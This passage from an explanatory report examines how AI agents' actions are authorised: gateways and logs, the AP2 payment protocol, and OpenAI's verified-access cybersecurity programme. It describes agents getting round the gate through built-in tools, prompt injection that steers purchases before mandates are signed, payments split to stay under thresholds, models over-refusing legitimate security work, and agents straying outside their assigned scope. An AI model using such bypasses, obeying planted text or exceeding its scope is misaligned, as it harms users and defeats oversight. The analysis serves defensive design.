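Kodathala puts the delay from the gate's decision at no more than 0.03 milliseconds, while the model takes one to twelve seconds to answer. A gateway on another machine adds a network trip. Kodathala cites a median of 53 milliseconds for a similar system that consults a registry in the cloud, which is still short for an agent that takes seconds to choose its next step.

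### Tools that bypass the gate

The clearest failure came when Kodathala connected the gateway to two existing agent programs and left their built-in tools on. The model used a built-in tool to carry out the sensitive action without contacting the gateway. aiAuthZ includes a program that scans an agent's settings for such overlaps. A stronger remedy is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest, in Kodathala's view, is to keep the passwords for outside services on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it can't log in to them.

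These remedies work for agents that the organisation knows about. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that anyone who can call a model's programming interface can create an agent that isn't connected to the gate. Their design also needs a helper program beside every agent, which they call the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. The first agent behind the gate requires several times as much code as one without it, though later agents can reuse most of that code. They consider checks inside the agent's own program sufficient if the agent has a small, fixed set of possible actions, it stays within one organisation's systems, and no outsider will ever need proof of what it did.

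A gate can also fail without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a component meant to verify their log checked nothing for fifty days while its status read "ready". Passoja lists tests that could catch a similar fault in a gate, such as replaying an old request, using a stolen token or asking for an unlisted tool. The gate should refuse each attempt, so an office could run the tests daily and investigate if the gate allowed one.

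### Permitted actions that are still wrong

As with the mistaken fraud letter, a request can pass every check and still be wrong. If the office owes a landlord €420 and the agent enters €4,200, the transfer satisfies the policy, and an employee who confirms thirty payments a day may miss the extra zero. Kodathala says aiAuthZ cannot prevent this kind of error, or a destructive action by an owner who is entitled to take it.

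When an AI agent follows planted instructions in the real user's session, as in the AgentDojo test, only the limits on recipients, arguments and the number of calls can block the resulting actions.

A series of small actions is harder still to judge. An agent could split €4,200 into five payments of €840, each below a €1,000 threshold for confirmation. A cap on the number of payments helps, but an office that pays hundreds of landlords needs a high cap. A daily limit on the total paid to each recipient would catch this case, but the office would have to think of that rule beforehand. Kodathala lists harmful sequences of permitted calls as an unsolved limitation, which aiAuthZ shares with other systems that approve actions one at a time.

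### Updates that cancel an approval

AGD voids an agent's credential whenever its configuration changes. This stops a company from getting approval for a careful agent and then running a different one. But correcting a spelling mistake in a tool's description also changes the fingerprint, which stops the agent until an issuer approves it again. In Tier 1, reapproval might require another outside assessment. An office that updates its agent often would be tempted to postpone security fixes or leave parts of the software out of the fingerprint.

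Some important changes might not affect the fingerprint. An office that rents a model from an AI company can't hash the model's parameters, only its name, and the company may change the model behind that name. Oswal and Cadeddu describe how an agent with a compromised component can then authenticate correctly and request only permitted actions, and the log will accurately record all of it. Their gate doesn't yet check an agent's components.

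In Passoja's diagram, the fingerprint arrives at the gate with the agent's request. A compromised machine could therefore send the approved fingerprint while running other software, unless the gate also required attestation from the hardware, as TRACE does. A practical scheme would probably also need to distinguish minor changes from those that require a new assessment, and let an issuer approve an update before the office installs it.

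### From approval to execution

A receipt for an approved transfer doesn't establish that the bank made that transfer. By default, aiAuthZ only returns "allow" or "deny", and the agent's own program then carries out the action. A compromised program could request approval to pay the landlord, receive it and then pay someone else. The gateway can be set up to forward approved calls itself, which prevents this. In AGD the payment service checks a token first, but the proposal doesn't specify the token's format. The token would have to specify the exact amount and account, or an agent could use it for a different transfer.

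Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, show that stronger cryptography at the approval stage doesn't solve this. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an agent demonstrate that a request satisfies a policy without revealing the private facts behind it. An agent could prove, for instance, that a payment is within a caseworker's limit without disclosing the limit. Let x be the public statement about the request and π the proof. Then

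Verify(x, π) = 1 does not imply q_executed = q_approved

where q_approved is the request that the proof covers and q_executed is what the software actually does. The agent creates the proof before the action, so the proof can't constrain what happens afterwards. Evidence of execution has to come from somewhere else, such as attested hardware or a receipt from the system that carried out the action.

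Circumstances may also change between approval and execution. For example, the gate might approve a transfer at 09:42, and the police might report the landlord's account as stolen at 09:45, before the bank executes the transfer at 09:50. The request would be identical, but the policy would no longer permit it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández include the circumstances in their formal model but not yet in their prototype. The prototype took about 0.35 seconds to create a proof and 0.31 seconds to check one, including the time to start the programs.

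*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) narrows the gap for changes to cloud computing systems. Several independent checkers first examine a structured proposal, such as one to shut down a server. If enough of them approve, the system creates a temporary credential that works only for that action on that server, typically for five minutes. Just before the shutdown, the system checks again that the server carries no traffic.

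He and Yu tested this on 10,000 simulated requests. In 300 of them, someone tried to use an approved credential for another action, on another resource or after it had expired, and the system refused every time. When He and Yu removed the single-action credentials, all 300 attempts became possible, because the agent still had broad standing access. The checks took 58 milliseconds on average. The test covered known types of failure in a controlled simulation, and the design assumes that no attacker controls the checking system. If that system's traffic information is out of date, it may approve the wrong shutdown, even though it records its reasons in full.

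The benefits office can't put a checker inside the bank, but it can ask for a token that names one amount and one account, keep the time between approval and payment short, and compare its receipts with the bank's statement. AGD's receipt has no field for the result, so without the statement, a payment the bank later rejected could look the same as one that reached the landlord.

### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

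A log that nobody can alter unnoticed conflicts with laws that require organisations to delete personal data, as EU law does in many situations. The office may break the law if it keeps a tenant's entry, but if it removes the entry from an ordinary hash chain, every later check will report tampering.

Kodathala's answer is to store the contents separately from the facts that the chain protects. aiAuthZ encrypts messages, arguments and results. Each entry's fingerprint covers the decision and a hash of the contents, but not the encrypted contents themselves:

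Yᵢ = H(Yᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ decision and other facts ‖ H(contents))

To erase a tenant's data, the gateway deletes the encrypted contents, marks the entry as redacted and logs the deletion as a new entry. All the formula's inputs remain, including H(contents), so the chain still passes verification. An investigator can confirm that the gateway permitted a suspension at 09:16 but can no longer read the income figures behind it.

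Deleting the contents may not satisfy every erasure duty, because the remaining entry can still show who asked for what and when, which may itself count as personal data. The office also has to clear its backups. aiAuthZ encrypts everything under one master key, so anyone who has that key can still read the deleted contents in an old backup. A separate key for each tenant would let the office make every copy of a tenant's data unreadable by destroying that tenant's key.

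Someone could also use the hash that stays in the chain to confirm a guess about short contents, as with Lena's flight request. The remedy is again to add a random value before hashing, and the gateway would have to delete that value along with the contents. But then a tenant who had kept an exact copy of the message could no longer show that it matches the log.

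## Signed permission to spend: payments made by AI agents

Lena's €200 limit was lost before it reached the airline because only the agents were responsible for passing it on. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts such limits in signed documents, which the shop and the companies handling the payment check for themselves. Google launched it in September 2025 with backing from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added rules for purchases that an agent makes while its user is away.

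AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model involved in a purchase as a possible attacker. Software without a language model has to do all the checking.

### The two mandates

AP2 calls its signed permissions mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how the user pays and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each has an open form, which sets limits in advance, and a closed form, which approves one exact purchase:

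| Mandate | Open form | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Permitted shops, products and quantities | The final cart, signed by the shop |
| Payment | Highest amount, permitted payees and cards, dates, total budget | Payee, amount, card and the cart's fingerprint |

The card network therefore learns who gets the money and how much, but not what the user bought. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires the shop to sign carts with a method that includes a random element, to stop the network from guessing a cart's contents from its fingerprint.

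The fingerprint also ties the two mandates together. If C is the cart with the shop's signature and H is the hash function, both closed mandates contain the same value:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(C)

A payment mandate attached to a different cart would therefore fail the check.

### A $199 purchase with the user present

In the documentation's example, an agent buys a pair of gold sneakers for $199. Suppose the buyer is Lena and she is watching. The purchase goes like this:

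1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs it.
2. The agent picks one of Lena's cards from her digital wallet, which AP2 calls the credential provider.
3. The agent writes both closed mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", an approval screen that runs without a language model.
4. Lena reads the details and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates with her key.
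5. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop compares the checkout mandate with its cart and passes the token to its payment processor.
7. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart and takes the money. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

AP2 adds little security here, and the specification acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often replace this process.

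### The same purchase with the user absent

Suppose the sneakers are sold out and Lena wants the agent to buy them when they return. She approves two open mandates, which permit one pair in women's size 9, from one shop, for at most $200. In the documentation's example, the mandates expire after an hour, but a restock could take weeks. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry period that lets the agent finish.

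The open mandates include the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them. When the sneakers are back in stock at $199, the agent signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks the product and quantity against Lena's limits, and the wallet checks the payee and the amount. If the agent tried to spend $240, the wallet would have to reject the payment.

If a shop can't tell whether a cart meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings Lena back to approve the final purchase. Her bank can still ask her to confirm the payment.

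This would not have saved her flight booking, in which three agents passed the request along, because the specification does not cover the transfer of mandates from one shopping agent to another.

### Who holds which signature

After the purchase, the signed documents are in several hands:

| Document | Signer if Lena was present | Signer if Lena was absent | Who can produce it later |
|---|---|---|---|
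| Open checkout mandate | None needed | Lena | Agent, shop |
| Open payment mandate | None needed | Lena | Agent, wallet, processor, perhaps the network |
| Closed checkout mandate, with the cart | Lena; the shop signs the cart | Agent; the shop signs the cart | Agent, shop |
| Closed payment mandate | Lena | Agent | Agent, wallet, processor, perhaps the network |
| Checkout receipt | Shop | Shop | Agent, shop |
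| Payment receipt | Processor | Processor | Agent, wallet, processor, perhaps the network |

"Lena" in this table may mean the company that provides her agent. AP2 allows that company to run the approval screen and sign with its own key, if shops and wallets trust it. The signature is then the company's claim that Lena agreed, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key she controls, especially if she later complains about the company's agent.

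The specification doesn't list the user among those who can produce the documents, so Lena would probably have to get her copies from the agent's provider.

### Deciding a dispute

If Lena disputes the charge, the card network typically decides the dispute. It has the payment mandate but must get the checkout mandate from the shop or the agent's provider, and AP2 doesn't yet offer an automated way to request it. Once it has both mandates, the network recalculates the cart's fingerprint, checks the signatures and limits, and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate.

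How much this helps depends on the complaint. If Lena paid $240, the mandates would show that the wallet approved a payment above her limit. If the shop sent red sneakers, its signature on the cart would show that it had promised gold ones. The receipts don't cover delivery, so somebody would still have to establish what was in the box. If Lena says she never approved anything, somebody would have to establish who controlled the signing key and the approval screen.

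But suppose Lena had asked for a men's 9 and the agent had written "women's 9" in the mandate. The documents would all agree, and the only evidence of the mistake would be in her conversation with the agent, which AP2 doesn't include in the mandates.

AP2 specifies how to check the evidence in a dispute over a wrong purchase, but its documentation leaves the payment networks to decide whether the user, the agent's developer, the shop or the card issuer is accountable.

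### Budgets and repeat purchases

An open mandate can also allow repeated purchases, such as one a month, within a total budget. If B is the budget, a the new payment and aᵢ the earlier ones, the wallet must check that

a + Σ aᵢ ≤ B

Someone has to keep a running total of spending under each mandate. If Lena's mandate sets a budget of $1,000 and permits two cards from different wallets, each wallet could approve $600 with no record of the other payment, bringing the total to $1,200.

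EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has proposed a remedy called Intent Services. These would let payment companies register a consumer's permission in a shared system and look up its current state before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo took comments on the draft until 30 September 2026. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* notes that nobody has to adopt it yet.

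An agent could also try to use a single-purchase mandate twice. AP2 makes the agent's own software mainly responsible for preventing this. That software must not approve a second cart until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Wallets and networks may refuse duplicates, but they don't have to. Lena's protection against paying for two pairs could therefore depend on code written by the company whose agent has gone wrong.

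The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so $200 is 20000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what Lena allowed.

### How a shop recognises an approved agent

AP2 limits what an agent can spend, but it leaves shops to decide which agents to deal with. Many shops block automated visitors because some are fraudulent. Mastercard says that one of merchants' main problems is telling legitimate agents from malicious bots.

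Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key that Visa publishes. The shop can then tell the card issuer that a verified agent started the transaction, as PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* describes. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents before they can pay and gives them tokens to use instead of the customer's card number.

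Recognising the agent doesn't establish what its user permitted, so Mastercard developed a second scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google. It produces signed evidence of the user's instructions, which shops and banks can check. If the user is absent, the shop can use this evidence to decide whether to ask for confirmation, according to The Paypers.

In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, received AP2 from Google and Verifiable Intent from Mastercard. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how permission is created and shared, and Verifiable Intent defines how it is proven. The alliance's payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using both as a starting point. A second group is working on how users can let agents sign in for them without handing over passwords.

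FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says the groups will evaluate and further develop the contributions, so the final standard may differ from AP2. FIDO also runs certification programmes that test whether products follow its standards. Nawrocki (2026) points out in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation helps Google stay at the centre of this market.

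### Use so far, and competing formats

Agents already make real purchases, but public figures are scarce. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, cites deployments by Visa and Mastercard without giving a number of transactions. McKinsey's often-quoted $3 trillion to $5 trillion is an estimate for 2030. Shikiar also describes hesitation whenever the stakes are high. In a consumer survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

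Shops also have to choose among formats. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol handles checkout, and x402 handles payments between programs, often in digital currency. In October 2026, Meta and the software company Sierra were developing another standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, with Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among the participants (PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) has the full list). Some formats can work together. For example, AP2 handles only the permission to pay and can run inside the Universal Commerce Protocol, which handles the rest of the purchase.

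PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for one protocol to win, because probably none will. Supporting several protocols is expensive, especially for small shops. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies are trying to make their protocols work together.

A shop's main reasons to accept mandates are new customers and better evidence when a customer disputes a charge. But its interests can conflict with the customer's. AP2 puts the spending limit in the payment mandate, which is meant for payment companies, but also lets a shop act as its own payment processor. Such a shop could learn that Lena will pay up to $200 and offer her agent fewer discounts next time.

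### Attacks that leave the signatures valid

In *Beyond the Mandate*, the fullest security study of version 0.2, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five configurations. They found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk threats. These tests show that the attacks are possible, but don't measure how often they would succeed against a company's live system.

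The mandates don't protect product listings, messages from the shop's agent or results from other tools, so an attacker can use any of these to steer the agent before anyone signs. The bad purchase then gets a valid mandate. Earlier researchers, cited by Aviv and colleagues, used planted text to manipulate an agent's product rankings and leak its user's data under version 0.1. Others found ways to reuse mandates, and version 0.2 addresses some of these methods.

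AP2 relies on the user's limits to cap the damage. This works well for Lena's sneakers, because her mandate names one product and one shop. A mandate for "a birthday present under $200" gives less protection, since an attacker who promoted an overpriced vase could take most of the money without exceeding any limit.

### Who bears the loss

Under US and EU payment law, liability for a payment depends on whether the customer authorised it. The US Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Lena gave her agent authority, so she would probably have to pay for a purchase within the limits she set.

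The rules for US debit cards can be harsher. According to the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is liable even if that person spends more than agreed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. These rules were written for people, and it is unclear how a court would apply them to software.

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive generally requires banks to refund payments that the customer didn't authorise. If the customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show that it authenticated the payment. A record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented.

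A signed mandate changes the evidence but none of these rules. If the agent spent $240, the $200 limit would support Lena's claim that she never authorised the payment. If it spent $199 on the wrong thing, the same document would help the bank argue that she did. In PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), Troy Mann of the payments company FIS asks whether a bank can prove who gave the machine permission to spend.

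Card network rules usually matter more than consumer law in determining whether the shop or the bank bears the loss from a fraudulent card payment. For online payments, the shop generally bears it, but the bank usually does if it verified the customer through a system such as 3-D Secure. Shops would have a strong reason to accept mandates if the networks treated them like this kind of verification. AP2 can't grant that protection, and its documentation says only that it will provide evidence to help networks set their rules.

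### A permitted purchase that the user didn't want

One example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The price limit and quantity fit easily into a mandate, but closeness to the stage doesn't because AP2's standard limits don't include it. The agent could list acceptable seats, if it knows them in advance, or developers could define a new kind of limit. A shop that doesn't recognise the new limit must treat it as failed, so the agent would have to bring the user back to approve the seats.

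If the agent leaves the condition about seat location out of the mandate, it can buy two seats at the back for $900 and still satisfy the mandate. The user could have noticed the omission when approving the mandate on screen, but people often skim such screens. A plain warning that the agent may choose any seat would probably help more than a stronger signature.

The user's remedies then depend on what the agent bought. EU consumers have the right to return most online purchases within 14 days, which would cover the wrong sneakers but not tickets for an event on a fixed date. The user could also try to claim against the agent's provider. AP2 sets no standard for how carefully an agent must interpret a request, so the outcome would depend on the provider's terms of service and on whether a court considers the back row a reasonable reading of "close".

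## Access by verified profession: OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work

A spending limit restrains an agent regardless of who uses it, but in cybersecurity the same request can be routine work for one person and a crime for another. Suppose Ines, who handles computer security at the benefits office, asks an AI model to find weaknesses in the website where tenants apply for help. A thief who wants the tenants' bank details could type the same request.

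OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could lead to a repair or a break-in. Refusing it would leave Ines without help, while answering it for everyone would also help the thief. OpenAI therefore checks who is asking and gives approved security workers help that it refuses to other users.

### From a pilot to three levels of access

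OpenAI started the programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale. Users who verified their identity faced fewer automated blocks. Teams that wanted a more permissive model needed an invitation.

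In April, OpenAI added more access levels and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused less security work (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). By 7 May there were three levels: GPT-5.5 by default, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write a program that exploits the flaw and offered to write a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to run it and reported that it had broken into a test service.

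At that stage, OpenAI expected GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. That changed in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI also trained to find unknown flaws and combine them into working attacks. Verified users now get a more capable model as well as a more permissive one.

The programme has also changed its name. In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider set of security products. CyberScoop described it as more open than Anthropic's restricted Mythos model but "still carefully gated". OpenAI then reorganised trusted access into two tiers, Blue and Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). It released its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November.

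### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In late 2026 the tiers work like this:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults, businesses and governments | Businesses, through their OpenAI representative |
| Intended work | Checking code, studying malware, responding to attacks, testing repairs | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, advanced research |
| General models that refuse less | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, plus GPT-6.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 |
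| Specialist models | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |

Blue approval therefore does not change how the newest general models respond, unless the organisation also has Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed Astra because the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI says it is working to extend Astra's reduced refusals to Blue. For now, an independent researcher has to choose between a newer model with ordinary safeguards and an older one that refuses less.

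### Checking a person and a company

An individual needs a paid plan and a well-protected account before starting the identity check. Willison (2026), in *14th April 2026*, wrote that the check uses a photo of a government ID, which the verification company Persona processes.

OpenAI requires each account to have two secure sign-in methods, including at least one physical security key, and turns off passwords and codes sent by email or text message. The private key must be impossible to copy off the device. When the user registers the device, it must supply signed information about its model (a form of attestation), so a passkey saved on a phone doesn't qualify. A user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. A user who turns this protection off loses access to Daybreak and has to repeat the identity check.

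These steps establish who Ines is, but not what she does for a living. Most countries don't license security researchers as they license surgeons, so OpenAI has no register to check. It may ask applicants about their organisation, their security skills and the work they plan, and it requires legal attestations, formal promises about how they will use the models. It doesn't publish how it weighs the answers. For an individual, "verified profession" seems to mean that OpenAI has verified the person's identity and judged their account of their work.

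Companies go through a different check. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an owner of the company's account applies, and Persona may ask a contact by email to complete a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable. Companies with Red must make staff sign in through the company's own login system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests from a company's software only if they come from approved internet addresses.

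### From an approved company to one request

Suppose OpenAI approves the benefits office for Blue. Nothing changes for Ines at first, because every control starts in the "off" position. Her request gets reduced refusals only after several further steps:

1. An administrator turns on Blue for the role that Ines holds, so a caseworker like Mara doesn't get it too.
2. If the office's own software will call the model, an owner of its OpenAI account turns on Blue separately for a named project. The default project can't have it.
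3. Ines switches Daybreak on before her request. Software instead uses the named project's key and includes the setting "daybreak_blue".
4. The request goes to a model that supports Blue.

This is ordinary role-based access control. OpenAI decides whether the office gets access, and the office decides which of its staff do. OpenAI states in its confirmation who may use the access, but relies on the office to assign the role correctly and remove it when someone changes jobs.

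Requests from software are harder to tie to a person. If several people share the project's key, the office has to keep its own record of who ran what.

The access is also for internal work only, so the office can't offer it to tenants or build it into a public service. Security firms approved as partners, such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, can use the models on behalf of their customers under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Their customers receive the findings but don't get access to the models.

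### What the models still refuse

OpenAI blocks requests in two ways. Separate software screens them, and the model itself has learned to refuse some of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue removed the screening software but left the model's own refusals in place. In August OpenAI measured how much this mattered for advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining an administrator's powers:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
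|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here because the test consisted of work that OpenAI reserves for Red. Blue would probably do better on the everyday tasks it is meant for, but OpenAI published no comparable figure for those. The test also measured only how often a model complied with requests, not whether its answers were correct or whether a real sender would have had permission.

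One of OpenAI's examples shows how much depends on verifying who gets access. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that gets past the permission prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which a thief could use to enter someone's accounts. The request contained no evidence that the user was authorised to do this, and the other three versions in the comparison refused it.

OpenAI's rules still limit approved users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. In May OpenAI said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft, the spread of malware and attacks on other people's systems. But if Ines names a website, the model usually can't tell whether the benefits office owns it. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

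Legitimate users have complained more about refusals than about lax checks. Axios reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.5-Cyber had persistently refused security researchers' requests, and presented the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% as its response.

### Private use against monitoring

Ines's prompts may describe unrepaired holes in the office's systems, so she has good reason not to want another company to store them. Eligible business customers can ask for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. But as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains, an attacker can split a break-in into requests that each look like ordinary research. OpenAI can't compare those requests with each other if it deletes each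 one after processing it.

OpenAI warned in April that customers might not be able to use its permissive models with Zero Data Retention, especially through another company's platform, where OpenAI has less information about the user. Daybreak approval still doesn't include Zero Data Retention, which customers have to arrange separately.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposed a compromise called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the conversations on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but can't read the text. The customer gets the full alert and may share details to appeal. OpenAI now generally requires this system for customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through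 the API with Zero Data Retention.

This protects Ines's secrets, but a short alert is a poor basis for judging her work. Approved testers routinely write exploits, and the work looks much the same when a tester has no permission. Only the customer has the details needed to tell the difference. It will want to investigate if an employee has gone rogue, but not if the customer itself is the attacker. OpenAI can still cut off a customer that refuses to explain an alert, though it might then punish an honest customer that is bound by confidentiality.

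Individuals don't have this choice, because Zero Data Retention has never covered personal ChatGPT plans.

Anthropic at first gave businesses less privacy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days if they used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic later said it would let companies with no-retention policies store the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers instead.

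### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, along with roughly 40 others that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026).

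In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model, bringing the total to about 200. They work in fields such as power, healthcare and communications. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted that the company declined to name them. CyberScoop reported that by then the model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Everyone else could use Claude Security, a product that scans code with Anthropic's public models.

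A short list is easier to supervise than thousands of accounts, and large software makers can protect many people by fixing one product. But in April, a hospital or city office had no obvious way to get onto the list, even if it had good reasons to be on it.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's method. It offers its current model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, and security teams can apply for advanced capabilities on several of its models. Foreign applicants may have less chance of getting access than the June expansion suggested. mythos.one's unofficial guide *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a weak source, stated in September that only US organisations could get the previous version, Mythos 5.1.

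OpenAI has moved the other way with its strongest specialist model. Even a company with Red needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

### Dishonest users, stolen accounts and unreliable agents

A security worker with a real passport and job can still steal from a client. The identity check may deter some from doing so, since OpenAI knows whom it approved, but it can't reveal what they intend. OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch the rest, though private use limits what it can monitor.

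The hardware key is a strong defence against theft, because Ines's account no longer has a password that someone could trick her into revealing. It protects much less against resale. OpenAI forbids sharing or selling access, but an approved user could log in with their own key, submit strangers' requests and pass on the answers. Monitoring might detect this if the requests covered an unusual mix of targets.

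Someone could also steal a project key. For GPT-6 Cyber, the list of approved internet addresses should stop a thief from using the key from any other address, but OpenAI doesn't describe the same default for the other models.

OpenAI's verification process has failed at least once. On a help page about Daybreak problems, the company apologises for a technical issue in the process. It then removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, whose owners could reapply but were not guaranteed approval. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many accounts were involved or whether anyone misused one.

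There appears to be no public report of an approved user carrying out an attack with these models. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), but the entry's AI-generated summary describes possible misuse, not an actual case. The absence of reports is only weak reassurance, since careful attackers would not reveal which tool they had used, and OpenAI would be the first to know.

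Approving Ines also does not make her agent reliable. If she tells it to test the tenants' website and it enters the payment system, she may have broken the law without meaning to. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It urges customers to use a mode in which software reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run, and it trained *GPT‑6 Cyber* to stay within the scope that researchers set. The office would be wise to add its own limits on which systems the agent can reach.

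### Who gets in, and who decides

Independent researchers, who find many serious flaws, can't apply for Red as individuals, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may lack the money for a paid plan or the time to apply.

Lack of money is the easiest of these problems to fix. In September OpenAI announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that it was committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, non-profits and open-source maintainers can register. Registering guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. A small organisation that can afford it could also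 hire one of OpenAI's partners.

OpenAI wrote in April that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria. Some of its requirements fit that description, such as a minimum age and a certified key, but others don't. For example, OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that favours well-known firms and is hard to contest. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Willison pointed out in April that the announcement stressed democratic access while the best tools still required an extra application form.

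A private company can probably judge a new model faster than a government office can. But a rejected applicant has no independent body to appeal to, and the company has commercial reasons to prefer large customers. Governments already have some influence. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI began that release with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and told the government who they were. This adds a second opinion to the company's own, but it might not reassure cybersecurity defenders outside the US.

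### Missing evidence

OpenAI said in April that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It doesn't appear to have published how many it has approved, rejected or removed. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how strict the checks are or how often they turn away honest people.

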